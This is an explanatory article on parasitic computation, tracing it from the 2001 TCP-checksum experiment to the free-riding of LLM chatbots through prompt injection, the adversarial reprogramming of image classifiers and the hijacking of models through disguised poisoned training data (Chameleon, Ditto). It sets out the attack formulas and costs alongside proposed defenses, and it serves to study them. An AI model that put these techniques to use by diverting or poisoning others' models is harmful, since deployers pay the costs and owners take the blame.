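# Parasitic computation and the unauthorized use of deployed AI models

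## What it means to use someone else's model for one's own work

Parasitic computation means using a system that someone else runs to do one's own computing, through inputs the system accepts as normal and without permission for that use. Four researchers at the University of Notre Dame, Albert-László Barabási, Vincent Freeh, Hawoong Jeong and Jay Brockman, introduced the name "parasitic computing" in a short paper in *Nature* in August 2001. They had made web servers in North America, Europe and Asia check possible answers to a logic puzzle without the owners' knowledge. They did not break into the servers, which only processed incoming messages as any machine on the internet does.

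People have since applied the same idea to machine-learning models, which do far more useful work per request than a web server's error check. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers perform other tasks by adding a pattern to the input, and described this as a form of parasitic computing. Other researchers have hijacked models by poisoning their training data. By 2026 the targets were commercial. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that turns the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into an engine for coding tools.

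### The 2001 experiment

Data crosses the internet in packets, some of which arrive damaged. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules web traffic then relied on for reliable delivery, detects damage with a checksum. The sender cuts the message into 16-bit words (strings of sixteen ones and zeros), adds them up, flips every bit of the total and puts the result in the packet's header. The receiving machine adds up the same words plus the flipped total. A binary number added to its flipped version always gives all ones, so any other result means damage, and the receiver drops the packet without replying. An undamaged packet passes up to the web server program, which has to answer every request and sends back an error message if it can't interpret one.

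The Notre Dame group wrote a candidate answer to their puzzle into the body of a packet and put the checksum of a correct answer in the header. A wrong candidate therefore looked like a damaged packet and got no reply, while a correct one passed the check and brought back an error message. Freeh explained the method to programmers in *Computing with the TCP checksum*, in Dr. Dobb's, where he reduced each packet to a test of whether a+b equals c. A long enough series of these tests can solve any computational problem.

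In a toy version of the encoding with 4-bit words, the puzzle has four true-or-false variables, A, B, C and D, and requires that exactly one of A and B is true and that C and D are both true. True is written as 1 and false as 0. The first word holds A and C, each with a zero in front of it (0A0C), and the second holds B and D in the same way (0B0D). Adding the two words puts A+B in the left pair of bits and C+D in the right pair. If exactly one of A and B is true, the left pair is 01. If C and D are both true, the right pair is 10. The words therefore add up to 0110, which is 6, for every correct answer and no wrong one. Flipping the bits gives 1001, which is 9, and this number goes in the header of every packet.

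| Candidate (A, B, C, D) | First word | Second word | Sum including the 9 | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0101 = 5 | 0001 = 1 | 15, or 1111 | Accepts the packet and replies |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0101 = 5 | 0000 = 0 | 14, or 1110 | Drops the packet |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0001 = 1 | 0001 = 1 | 11, or 1011 | Drops the packet |

There are sixteen candidates, so the attacker sends sixteen packets and gets two replies, one for each correct answer. The example in *Nature* had sixteen variables, so it had 65,536 candidates and needed as many packets. These puzzles, called satisfiability problems, suit the method because each candidate can go to a different machine. They are also important because nobody knows a fast general method for solving the harder versions.

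A missing reply did not prove that a candidate answer was wrong, because a correct one could get lost on the way. The group measured this by repeatedly sending known correct answers to several machines, and the share that went missing ranged from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 17,000. Freeh's remedy was to resend the candidate whenever no reply came, which made an already inefficient method less efficient.

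In parasitic computation, the remote server contributed only a few additions and one comparison for each candidate solution, which it performed while verifying a checksum. To obtain them, the home machine had to build a packet, open a connection, send the packet and wait, which in the simplest version took four outgoing messages and one or two incoming ones. Freeh estimated that the overhead was several hundred times the benefit. A desktop computer would have solved the puzzle much sooner by working on it alone, and he concluded that the method was no threat as it stood. He also doubted that anyone could improve it much, because the checksum is too simple a function to yield more work per packet.

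The paper caused a stir anyway, mostly over consent. By then, volunteers had chosen to install software on nearly three million computers for SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The Notre Dame researchers gave the owners of the servers they used no such choice. Scientific American's *'Parasitic Computing' Can Use Your PC When You're Not Looking* reported at the time that the researchers thought their work raised questions about who owns resources that people make available on the internet.

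### When a diversion pays

Barabási and his co-authors wrote that the method would be practical only if the work exported to other machines exceeded the work of exporting it. The same condition applies to any model that someone diverts, and a full statement of it would include the other costs.

Let *v* be what one completed request is worth to the attacker. Let *s* be the cost of sending the request and reading the reply, *d* the cost of making it pass for normal use, and *P* the one-time cost of preparation. After *n* requests the attacker is ahead only if

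*n* × *v* > *P* + *n* × (*s* + *d*).

If *s* + *d* is larger than *v*, every request adds to the attacker's loss. The checksum computer was in this position because *s* was several hundred times *v*. If *v* is larger than *s* + *d*, the attacker recovers the preparation after *P* / (*v* − *s* − *d*) requests and profits from then on.

If anyone can buy the work openly, its value *v* to the attacker is also no more than its market price, however much it costs the victim. It may well be worth less, if the diverted model is weaker than the one the attacker would have chosen or keeps returning to its official task. A defender can therefore deter anyone who only wants the work by raising *s*, *d* or *P* until buying it honestly is cheaper, without having to make diversion impossible.

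### Models, tokens and bills

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model does well on example data. The weights usually stay fixed after training. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. Training is a large one-time expense, but each inference request also costs money, and a diversion shifts that recurring cost onto someone else.

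Most businesses that use language models do not train their own. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes a market in which a small number of general-purpose models support a wide range of applications. A provider runs such a model and sells access to deployers, who build it into their own products, such as a support chatbot on a shop's website. When a customer types a question, the deployer's software sends it to the provider along with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that tells the model what the application is for. In NIST's example, the prompt sets the model up as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The application's assigned purpose is the set of tasks the deployer intends it to do.

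Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a list that took effect on August 31, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The system prompt counts as input every time the deployer sends it, but providers charge less for text they have recently stored. On Haiku, stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price.

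The shop's customers pay nothing to chat, but the deployer pays the provider for every token, whatever the conversation is about. Many providers also offer their own chat services with a free allowance, which they pay for themselves. Free-riding means using such an application or allowance for work outside its assigned purpose or its terms, at the expense of whoever pays for it.

Hou and colleagues trace a typical request. The user signs in, and the service issues a temporary credential, which the user's browser or app attaches to each message. The service checks the credential, looks up the account's permissions and remaining allowance, runs the model, and records the tokens against the account. These steps establish who sent the request and how much that account has used, but not what the work is for, so a request for computer code can pass all of them on a service meant for questions about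 burritos.

Anthropic's billing guide assumes that an average support conversation uses about 3,700 tokens. On Haiku that costs between 0.4 cents, if nearly all the tokens are input, and 1.9 cents, if nearly all are output. If a free-rider has the same chatbot read 100,000 tokens of a software project and write 10,000 tokens of code, the deployer pays 10 cents for the input and 5 cents for the output, as much as for eight to forty support conversations. On Fable 5.2 the same job would cost $1.20. The free-rider sends about 400 kilobytes of text, which costs practically nothing. The sending cost *s*, which made the 2001 checksum scheme impractical, has almost disappeared, and the attacker's remaining work is preparation and disguise.

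Part of that preparation may be prompt injection, which is input text that makes a language model follow the writer's instructions instead of the deployer's. It works because, as NIST explains, the system prompt and the user's message reach the model joined together as text, with no technical barrier between instructions and data. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row. That placement rests more on practitioners' judgment than on reported cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP noted that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents. Free-riding does not always require prompt injection, because an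 ordinary question is enough if the system prompt never rules out other topics or the model answers despite the prompt's limits.

### Threats that look similar

In what NIST calls model extraction, an attacker queries a model to learn about the model itself, such as its weights or architecture. An attacker who succeeds in copying the model can run the copy and no longer needs the original. A free-rider learns nothing about the weights and has to return to the original for each new piece of work, so the victim's loss grows with use and stops when access stops.

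**Eliciting forbidden content.** NIST uses the term misuse enablement for attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on a system, such as those meant to prevent harmful output. The techniques overlap with free-riding, since both may involve overriding a system prompt. But the complaint is different, because a free-rider's request is often one the provider would serve for a paying customer. A filter for dangerous content would not normally block a request to sort a list, for example. For this reason, Hou and colleagues exclude misuse that consists only of prohibited content from their study.

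In a **denial of wallet** attack, an attacker floods a pay-per-use service with requests just to run up its owner's bill. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) gave the first academic analysis of the attack, in serverless computing, where a cloud platform runs small programs on demand and charges for each run. An ordinary denial-of-service flood uses up a server's capacity until the service fails. A serverless platform responds to the flood by starting more programs, so the service stays up and the bill grows. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) accordingly describes the attack as causing financial damage without disrupting availability.

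The attacker in a denial-of-wallet attack throws the output away. Kelly and colleagues compared the motive to sabotage, and imagined a company that slowly inflates a young competitor's usage, lets the competitor borrow and invest on the strength of its apparent success, and then stops. They knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote. Because the saboteur has no use for the output, the inequality above does not apply, and a defense that only makes diversion unprofitable will not discourage someone who is willing to pay to do harm. Sabotage and free-riding can still look the same on the victim's invoice. Kelly and colleagues described a slow version of the attack, which they called leeching, that keeps its request rate low enough to pass for legitimate traffic, and a careful free-rider would produce much the same pattern.

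OWASP's list groups these problems under "unbounded consumption", which covers outages, runaway costs and the cloning of models through excessive queries. The category rose from tenth place to sixth in 2026. The grouping is useful to security teams because quotas help against all of these problems, but it doesn't distinguish attackers who wanted the model's output from those who didn't.

Using someone else's model for one's own work differs from breaking into a computer, where the intruder runs their own code on the victim's machine or reads files there. The 2001 scheme used only what web servers offer to everyone, and Elsayed and colleagues stress that reprogramming a neural network gives no access to the computer that hosts it. Using a stolen password or access key is a borderline case, because the requests are normal in form but the attacker has taken over someone's identity to send them.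 Hou and colleagues include such access in their threat model alongside legitimate free accounts and anonymous sessions, and in practice the same software may use all three.

### What to ask of a case

An analysis of any diversion should start with the access the attacker needs. NIST distinguishes, among others, attackers who can only send queries, attackers who control some of the training data, and attackers who can modify the model. Query access is the easiest to get, since anyone can query a public chatbot. Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. The 2001 scheme required only a server's address, while Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the model's weights while preparing the attack, which the user of a commercial chatbot normally cannot do.

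The victim's loss and the attacker's gain both vary. The servers used in the Notre Dame experiment lost a few processor cycles, too few for any owner to notice. A deployer who pays by the token loses money on each request, and a provider with a free service loses capacity it had set aside for other users. The attacker may get as little as one comparison or as much as a working program. Quality matters as much as quantity, because a poor result lowers *v* without lowering the victim's bill.

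It also matters whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory. The 2001 experiment used real servers on the open internet, but it was a demonstration, and the researchers had no use for the answers. A method that works on a researcher's own copy of a model shows that diversion is possible, but not that the inequality holds for a live service with rate limits and staff who read the logs.

Barabási and his co-authors thought their scheme could not be blocked without breaking the internet, since any machine that stopped verifying checksums would stop communicating. Freeh later reported rules that could detect checksum parasites. In practice, the resources needed to run the scheme limited it. Owners of paid services can also cap requests or spending, but Kelly and colleagues pointed out that throttling turns an attack on the owner's finances into an attack on availability, because the service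 stops for legitimate users too once the cap is reached.

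## Image classifiers reprogrammed to do other tasks, 2018

The 2001 method got a few additions out of each request, whereas an image classifier performs billions of operations to label one photograph. In June 2018, Elsayed and two colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, took neural networks that sort photographs into categories such as goldfish and ostrich and made them count squares and read handwritten digits. They did this without changing the networks. They added one fixed pattern to every picture they submitted, then used their own table to convert the networks' labels into answers to the new task. They called this adversarial reprogramming.

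Adversarial programs are named after adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a photo of a cat with faint noise that a classifier labels as a computer. The attacker usually picks the wrong answer in advance, which doesn't help someone who wants the model to work out the answer. An adversarial program is a single pattern that also works on new inputs whose answers the attacker does not know.

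### How the pattern works

The six target networks had learned to recognize 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each picture, a network outputs a probability for every label. The simplest new task was counting squares. The researchers drew pictures, 36 pixels on a side, with one to ten identical white squares on a four-by-four grid. They placed each one in the center of a 299-by-299-pixel picture and filled the remaining area, more than 98% of the total, with the pattern. The result looks like a small grid of squares inside a wide frame of colored noise.

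The frame has a short formula:

*P* = tanh(*W* ⊙ *M*)

Here *P* is the adversarial program, not the preparation cost that *P* stood for earlier. *W* holds an adjustable number for each color value of each pixel, about 268,000 in all. *M* is a mask, with 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so the mask blanks out the center. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range these networks use for pixel values. The method works without the mask, which only makes the pictures easier for people to understand.

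The attacker then submits

*A* = *X* + *P*,

where *X* is the small picture with zeros around it. *X* changes with every query and *P* never does.

The mapping from the classifier's labels to the new task's answers is arbitrary. The researchers let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

To find a good *W*, the attacker needs example pictures with known answers, and looks for the values that minimize

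−log *p*(*h*(*y*) | *A*) + λ‖*W*‖².

In this expression *y* is the correct answer, *h*(*y*) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and *p* is the probability that the network gives that label when it receives *A*. Suppose the picture shows three squares, and the label for that answer is "white shark". If the network gives "white shark" a probability of 0.001, the first term is 6.9, and if it gives 0.9, the term is 0.1. The second term penalizes large entries in *W* to keep the program from fitting accidental features of the example pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

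An optimization algorithm works backward through the network to calculate how each entry of *W* affects the total, changes all the entries slightly, and repeats this with new pictures. Developers train neural networks the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and only the frame changes. The backward calculation uses the weights, so the attacker needs access to them.

The frame can change the task because a deep network is nonlinear, so the values in the frame can alter how the network processes the picture in the center. In a linear model, they could only push every answer toward the same label. Once the program is ready, the attacker only has to add it to each picture and look up the network's answer in the conversion table.

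### Results on six networks

The researchers repeated the procedure with two harder tasks, classifying the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset and the small color photographs in CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten categories, so guessing would score about 10% on either.

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photos | MNIST digits, network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
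| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% | 93.25% |

The counting scores are the highest but are the weakest evidence, because preparation almost certainly covered every picture in the test. Sixteen grid positions allow only 58,650 different pictures with one to ten squares, and preparation used millions of pictures. The digit and photo scores come from pictures that the researchers had kept out of preparation, so the programs had not simply memorized the answers.

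The last column shows the same attack on untrained networks. With one exception it did poorly, so the attacker is mostly exploiting the owner's training and not just the owner's hardware. But the new task does not have to resemble the old one. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that the images looked nothing like photographs, the trained networks still classified 96.8 to 97.2% of them correctly.

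Adversarial training, a standard defense against adversarial examples, adds such examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. An Inception V3 network trained this way still reached 97.5% on the digits, almost the same score as the ordinary version. Elsayed and colleagues suggested several reasons why the defense didn't help. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to familiar kinds of images, while an adversarial program can be as large as the attacker likes and comes with unfamiliar data. The attacker also wants the network to perform a new task rather than make one specific mistake.

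A frame of colored noise is easy to spot, so the researchers tried to conceal it. They shrank the frame, then made it almost invisible, and finally hid the program and a scrambled digit inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The altered photograph looked much like the original, and Inception V3 could still identify the digit, but each kind of concealment lowered the accuracy. The researchers hid every digit in the same photograph, so a provider that kept its users' images would have seen it repeatedly.

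### The warning

Elsayed and colleagues described theft of computing as the most direct danger. They gave the example of a company that stores people's photographs online and runs a classifier on them. An attacker might reprogram that classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and then open accounts for sending spam. The company would pay for the computation behind every captcha. The researchers did not test captchas, and the closest task they tested was recognizing handwritten digits.

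"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" identifies a major danger beyond the theft of computing power, which is that attackers could use a model for work that breaks its provider's ethical rules. Companies that sell machine learning often restrict what customers may do with it. The paper also considers recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker who found inputs that made such a network perform a few elementary operations, such as adding one to a counter, could combine those operations into larger programs. The paper mentions the possibility of AI assistants being turned into spies or spam bots.

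It is unclear whether the captcha scheme would be illegal. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) applies section 1030 of the US criminal code, the main American law on computer misuse, to this case. Under a narrow reading, the scheme does not violate the law's rule on unauthorized access, because the attacker bypasses no technical barrier. Under a broader reading it could, since the attack arguably breaks the service's terms. A separate clause, on knowingly sending code or commands that impair a system, would apply as worded.

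### Whether it ever paid

Each reprogramming query takes the attacker little computation compared with what it gains. The attacker adds the frame, uploads one small picture and reads one label, while the victim runs the whole network. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) extended the method to text by learning which words to substitute for which. They noted that a more powerful way of converting the input, such as a translation model, would defeat the purpose because it would take as much computation as a new classifier.

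The gain from each query is also tiny. Cloud platforms at the time charged between $0.17 and $1.50 for 1,000 image queries, according to *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), so a stolen query was worth at most about 0.15 cents. The tasks in the 2018 experiments were worth less than that. Because the squares are all alike, a few lines of code can count them by adding up the picture's brightness. An ordinary laptop can train a small network to read MNIST digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the reprogrammed networks scored about as well as a simple, older type of network that an attacker could run at home.

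Needing the weights is a bigger obstacle, because someone who has a network's weights can usually run the network. The researchers got their weights from a public software library. An attacker could use a public copy to prepare a program and then use it against a company that runs the same network, but would save only the cost of running software that is free to download.

Preparation also took a lot of computation. With the settings that Elsayed and colleagues list, fitting the digit program to Inception V3 meant running about 24 million pictures forward and backward through the model on the attacker's own machines. Each stolen query saves one forward run, so the attacker would have to steal more than 24 million digit readings to save as much computation as preparation used. The researchers were not trying to minimize computation, and a thief could probably manage with much less.

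Later work removed the need for access to the model's weights. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) submitted many slightly different versions of the program and used only the model's answers to estimate how to adjust it. They tried this on commercial services, including one from Clarifai that screens images for nudity, drugs and gore. With 24,000 queries, which cost about $23, they turned it into a classifier that recognized autism from brain-scan data with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. They presented the method as a way to build medical classifiers from scarce data, and it did better than conventional training. Networks that they trained from scratch or adapted in the usual way scored only 50 to 53% on the same data.

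The researchers paid the normal price for every query, so this was not theft. Someone who reprograms a model on a metered service is a customer with an unusual use, and the provider loses nothing. The method takes computing without payment only if the queries are free or are charged to someone else's account. Even then, the victim's model may not be the best one to use. Tsai and colleagues' method reached 70% accuracy on the autism data with ResNet 50, which anyone can download, and this was slightly more than it reached with Clarifai's service.

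More capable models have made the attack less attractive. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested query-only reprogramming on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, using satellite photographs of different kinds of land. When asked directly, GPT-4o classified 59.4% of them correctly, at a cost of $14.60 for the whole test set. Two reprogramming methods scored 59.1% and 60.1% but raised the total cost to $72 and $101. GPT-4o appears to be insensitive to the small changes to a picture that these methods depend on.

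Zhang and colleagues then tried a much cheaper method. They sent GPT-4o 160 example pictures, once each, and used its answers to prepare a small network on their own computer. They reprogrammed that network instead, and it scored 87.2% at a total cost of $0.30. On a Clarifai service, the same approach reached 83.2% for $0.20, while the best query-only method reached 72.1% for $67.30. Someone who wanted only the result would therefore query the service briefly, and the provider's loss would end when the queries did.

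There appears to be no public record of anyone using adversarial reprogramming to steal computing outside a laboratory. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations and asked each which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, the corruption of training data, six chose theft of the model, and none chose reprogramming. This is weak evidence about actual attacks, since each organization could name only one threat and only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), written for the security company NCC Group, nccdavid listed reprogramming as a way to steal computing but judged that it might be difficult to exploit in production. The operators that Hou and colleagues (2026) describe do not need an optimized pattern.

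The concern about work that breaks a provider's rules has more support, though again only from laboratory studies. In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) used networks trained to recognize emotions in faces to identify people, without altering the pictures. They compared a network's output scores for an unknown face with its scores for known faces and chose the closest match. With two of the four networks, this identified the right person out of 40 more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They tested only their own models, hosted on Amazon's cloud. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) reported a query-only search that repurposed an image-safety classifier for an unrelated task by exploiting its existing biases. This method also has no known use in practice.

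The market price matters less to someone with such a purpose than to someone who only wants to recognize faces and can run a better program at home. Both papers point out that the model's owner may take the blame for what the attacker does with it, which could matter more to the attacker than the computing.

### Proposed defenses

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposes randomizing the network while it runs, so that an attacker cannot tune a program to one fixed set of calculations. Its tests covered only attackers who had the network's weights, which attackers of a commercial service seldom have.

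*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense against attackers who can only send queries. These attackers have to submit thousands of nearly identical pictures while they adjust the program, and the defense detects this repetition. The provider stores each user's queries in compressed form and measures the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the provider blocks the account, and the attacker has to open another one.

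In one test, the attackers reprogrammed AlexNet, an early image classifier, to grade eye damage from diabetes. This took 134,400 queries and set off the detector 2,266 times, so an attacker would have needed more than 2,000 accounts. In a second version, the attackers prepared the program on a different network that they controlled and used AlexNet only for final adjustments. This took 14,400 queries and set off the detector 208 times, with no loss of accuracy. An account lasted for 60 to 70 queries in both versions, so the second needed fewer accounts only because it used fewer queries. An attacker would still need about 200 accounts to get a result that a free network can produce on a home computer.

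Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it, and that they assumed unlimited storage for old queries. They set the threshold so that about one ordinary query in 1,000 would trigger it, which would mean about a thousand false alarms a day for a service that receives a million pictures daily. People who upload long bursts of similar photographs might trigger it more often. An attacker who has the victim's weights can skip the adjustment stage, and the detector would then have to recognize the finished program from the frame that all its queries share.

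Other suggestions are more general. In *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, the Ericsson engineers Isaac and Reno recommended keeping a model's parameters secret, monitoring its behavior and updating it regularly. Updates could help because Elsayed and colleagues fitted a separate program to each network, and a program may stop working when the owner changes the weights. The attacker would then have to fit a new one after every update. Ghorbel and colleagues proposed training a model to unlearn tasks the owner wants to rule out, or compressing it until it has little capacity for anything except its official task.

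Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), treated reprogramming as a form of abuse and recommended strong authentication and closing the offender's account. Its example was a facial recognition service with weak access controls, which outsiders build into a harmful app such as a deepfake generator, though such an attack would not require an adversarial program.

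## Models hijacked through poisoned training data

In model hijacking, an attacker adds examples to the training set while the owner is still collecting data, so that the finished model performs both its official task and the attacker's. Adversarial reprogramming, by contrast, works only through a trained model's inputs. Salem, Backes and Zhang introduced model hijacking in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) and tested it on image classifiers.

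The attacker has to get examples into the training data and later send queries to the deployed model, but does not need to know the model's weights or architecture or take part in the training run. Many owners gather data from several suppliers or from the web, which gives outsiders the opportunity to add examples. Salem and colleagues gave the example of federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without pooling their data.

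A hijacker poisons training data to make a model perform a new task, while keeping it good at its official task so that the owner notices nothing. Of the older attacks on training data, ordinary data poisoning aims to make a model less accurate, and a backdoor attack aims to make it give one fixed answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a white square in the corner of a picture.

Salem and colleagues named two harms. The first is parasitic computing, in which the owner pays to train and host a model that the attacker uses for free. The second is accountability risk, in which the owner may take the blame if the attacker's service is illegal or unethical. Their examples were an ordinary image classifier that secretly recognizes faces in pornographic films, and one that sorts people by sexuality from their facial features.

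### Disguising the attacker's pictures

The simplest approach is to mix the attacker's labeled pictures directly into the owner's training data. It works well, but anyone who looked through a collection of animal and vehicle photographs would notice thousands of handwritten digits. Salem and colleagues therefore built a network called the Camouflager, which redraws the attacker's pictures to resemble the owner's.

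The Camouflager takes two pictures at a time, one from the attacker's task, such as a handwritten 7, and a decoy that looks like the victim's data, such as a photograph of a frog. Two encoders, which are stacks of network layers, each condense one picture into a smaller set of numbers. A decoder joins the two sets and generates a new picture from them.

Call the decoy *x*ₒ, the attacker's picture *x*ₕ and the new picture *x*꜀. Training adjusts the Camouflager to make this sum as small as possible:

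‖*x*꜀ − *x*ₒ‖ + ‖*F*(*x*꜀) − *F*(*x*ₕ)‖

The first term, the visual loss, adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the new picture and the decoy. Making it small keeps the picture looking like a frog. The second term, the semantic loss, compares the new picture with the 7 using *F*, a ready-made image network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. In the experiments, *F* was most of MobileNetV2, which anyone can download. Making this term small keeps the content of the 7. Both terms can be small at once because an image network reacts to faint patterns that people barely see, which is also what makes adversarial examples possible. The researchers made new pairs of pictures in every round of training, so the Camouflager learned to hide any digit in any decoy.

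As in adversarial reprogramming, the attacker also needs a conversion table for the labels. Salem and colleagues matched labels by position, so the first CIFAR-10 class, "airplane", stands for 0, "automobile" for 1 and "horse" for 7. The attacker adds the disguised 7 to the training set with the label "horse". Once the owner has trained and released the model, the attacker runs a new digit through the Camouflager, submits the result and reads the answer "horse" as a 7.

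This procedure, the Chameleon attack, works best when the attacker's pictures differ greatly from the victim's. It did less well when the researchers hid photographs of faces among the CIFAR-10 photographs, because the content of the disguised pictures stayed too close to that of the decoys. A variant called Adverse Chameleon subtracts a third term:

‖*x*꜀ − *x*ₒ‖ + ‖*F*(*x*꜀) − *F*(*x*ₕ)‖ − ‖*F*(*x*꜀) − *F*(*x*ₒ)‖

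The minus sign makes the sum smaller as the new picture's content moves away from the decoy's. The Camouflager therefore learns to draw a picture that looks like a frog but that an image network does not process like one.

### What the hijacked classifiers could do

Salem and colleagues reported two measures. The attack success rate is the hijacked model's accuracy on new, disguised pictures from the attacker's task. Utility is its accuracy on the official task, which they compared with the accuracy of a model trained without the attacker's pictures.

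| Official task | Hidden task | Attack | Attack success rate | Success without disguise | Official accuracy, hijacked | Official accuracy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | MNIST digits | Chameleon | 99% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| CelebA faces | MNIST digits | Chameleon | 99.5% | 99.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | CelebA faces | Adverse Chameleon | 73.7% | 80.0% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
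| CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 photos | Adverse Chameleon | under 60% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

The CelebA task sorts photographs of celebrities into eight groups, according to whether the person wears heavy makeup, has an open mouth and is smiling. The success rate of 73.7% is well above chance and not far below the 80.4% that a clean model reaches when trained for this task. But hiding the CelebA task lowered accuracy on the official task by 3.8 points, which a careful owner might notice. Hiding the digits lowered it by only half a point. In the two models whose official task was CelebA, accuracy on that task rose, probably because the extra pictures kept the models from fitting accidental details of their training data.

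The hijacked models classified undisguised digits with only about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, so only someone with the Camouflager can use the hidden task. The same Camouflagers worked on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with 100 classes.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used so much poisoned data. The results in the table come from adding 40,000 disguised pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker supplied 44% of the data. For the digits, 10,000 pictures, or 17% of the data, worked just as well. For the faces, cutting the number to 20,000 lowered the success rate to 63.2%. An owner would also have had reason to suspect individual pictures, since the disguise left visible traces and a frog labeled "horse" looks like a mistake.

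In Chameleon, the hidden task also can't have more classes than the official one. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this by sending two queries per picture, the first to find a group of classes and the second to pick one within it, but the success rate fell below 30%.

### Ditto: an answer hidden in the choice of words

Text generators are harder to hijack because an attacker can't add faint noise to a sentence, as they could to an image, and because a translator or summarizer returns prose instead of the label the attacker wants. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) solves both problems with an attack called Ditto, which leaves the input unchanged and encodes the label in the function words of the output. This works because a text has many acceptable translations or summaries, so the choice among them can carry information.

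Suppose a company is training a summarizer, and an attacker wants to use it to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. The attacker divides stop words (common words such as articles and pronouns) into two lists. Each word gets a weight equal to 1 minus its share of all the stop words in the attacker's material, so rarer words count slightly more.

| List | Word | Occurrences per 1,000 stop words | Weight |
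|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | the | 200 | 0.80 |
| Favorable | its | 20 | 0.98 |
| Favorable | which | 10 | 0.99 |
| Unfavorable | a | 150 | 0.85 |
| Unfavorable | that | 60 | 0.94 |
| Unfavorable | this | 30 | 0.97 |

The attacker takes a favorable review and shortens it with a public summarizer to "A slow film with a wonderful cast". The attacker then uses the favorable list to change this to "The slow film with its wonderful cast", and plants the review and the altered summary in the company's training data. For unfavorable reviews, the attacker alters the summaries with words from the other list. After training on thousands of such pairs, the company's model learns to use different small words when it summarizes the two kinds of review.

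Later the attacker submits a new review and receives the summary "The film, which starts slowly, finds its feet in a fine finale." The favorable words add up to 0.80 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.77, and the only unfavorable word, "a", scores 0.85, so the review is classified as favorable. The weights matter when the counts are equal: a summary with one "the" and one "this" would be unfavorable, by 0.97 to 0.80.

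In the real attack, a program alters the texts. It uses a masked language model, which fills in blanks in sentences, to propose words to substitute or insert. It scores each version by adding its similarity in meaning to the original, which is at most 1, to the share of its words that come from the right list. A ten-word version with two listed words and a similarity of 0.95 scores 1.15, while one with four listed words and a similarity of 0.85 scores 1.25. The program keeps the highest-scoring version and repeats the process on it.

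Si and colleagues tested Ditto mainly on a model that translates English into German. They split 232 German stop words into two lists, or more when the hidden task had more classes, and compared the hijacked translator with a model trained only for the hidden task.

| Hidden task | Classes | Hijacked translator | Model trained only for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
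| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
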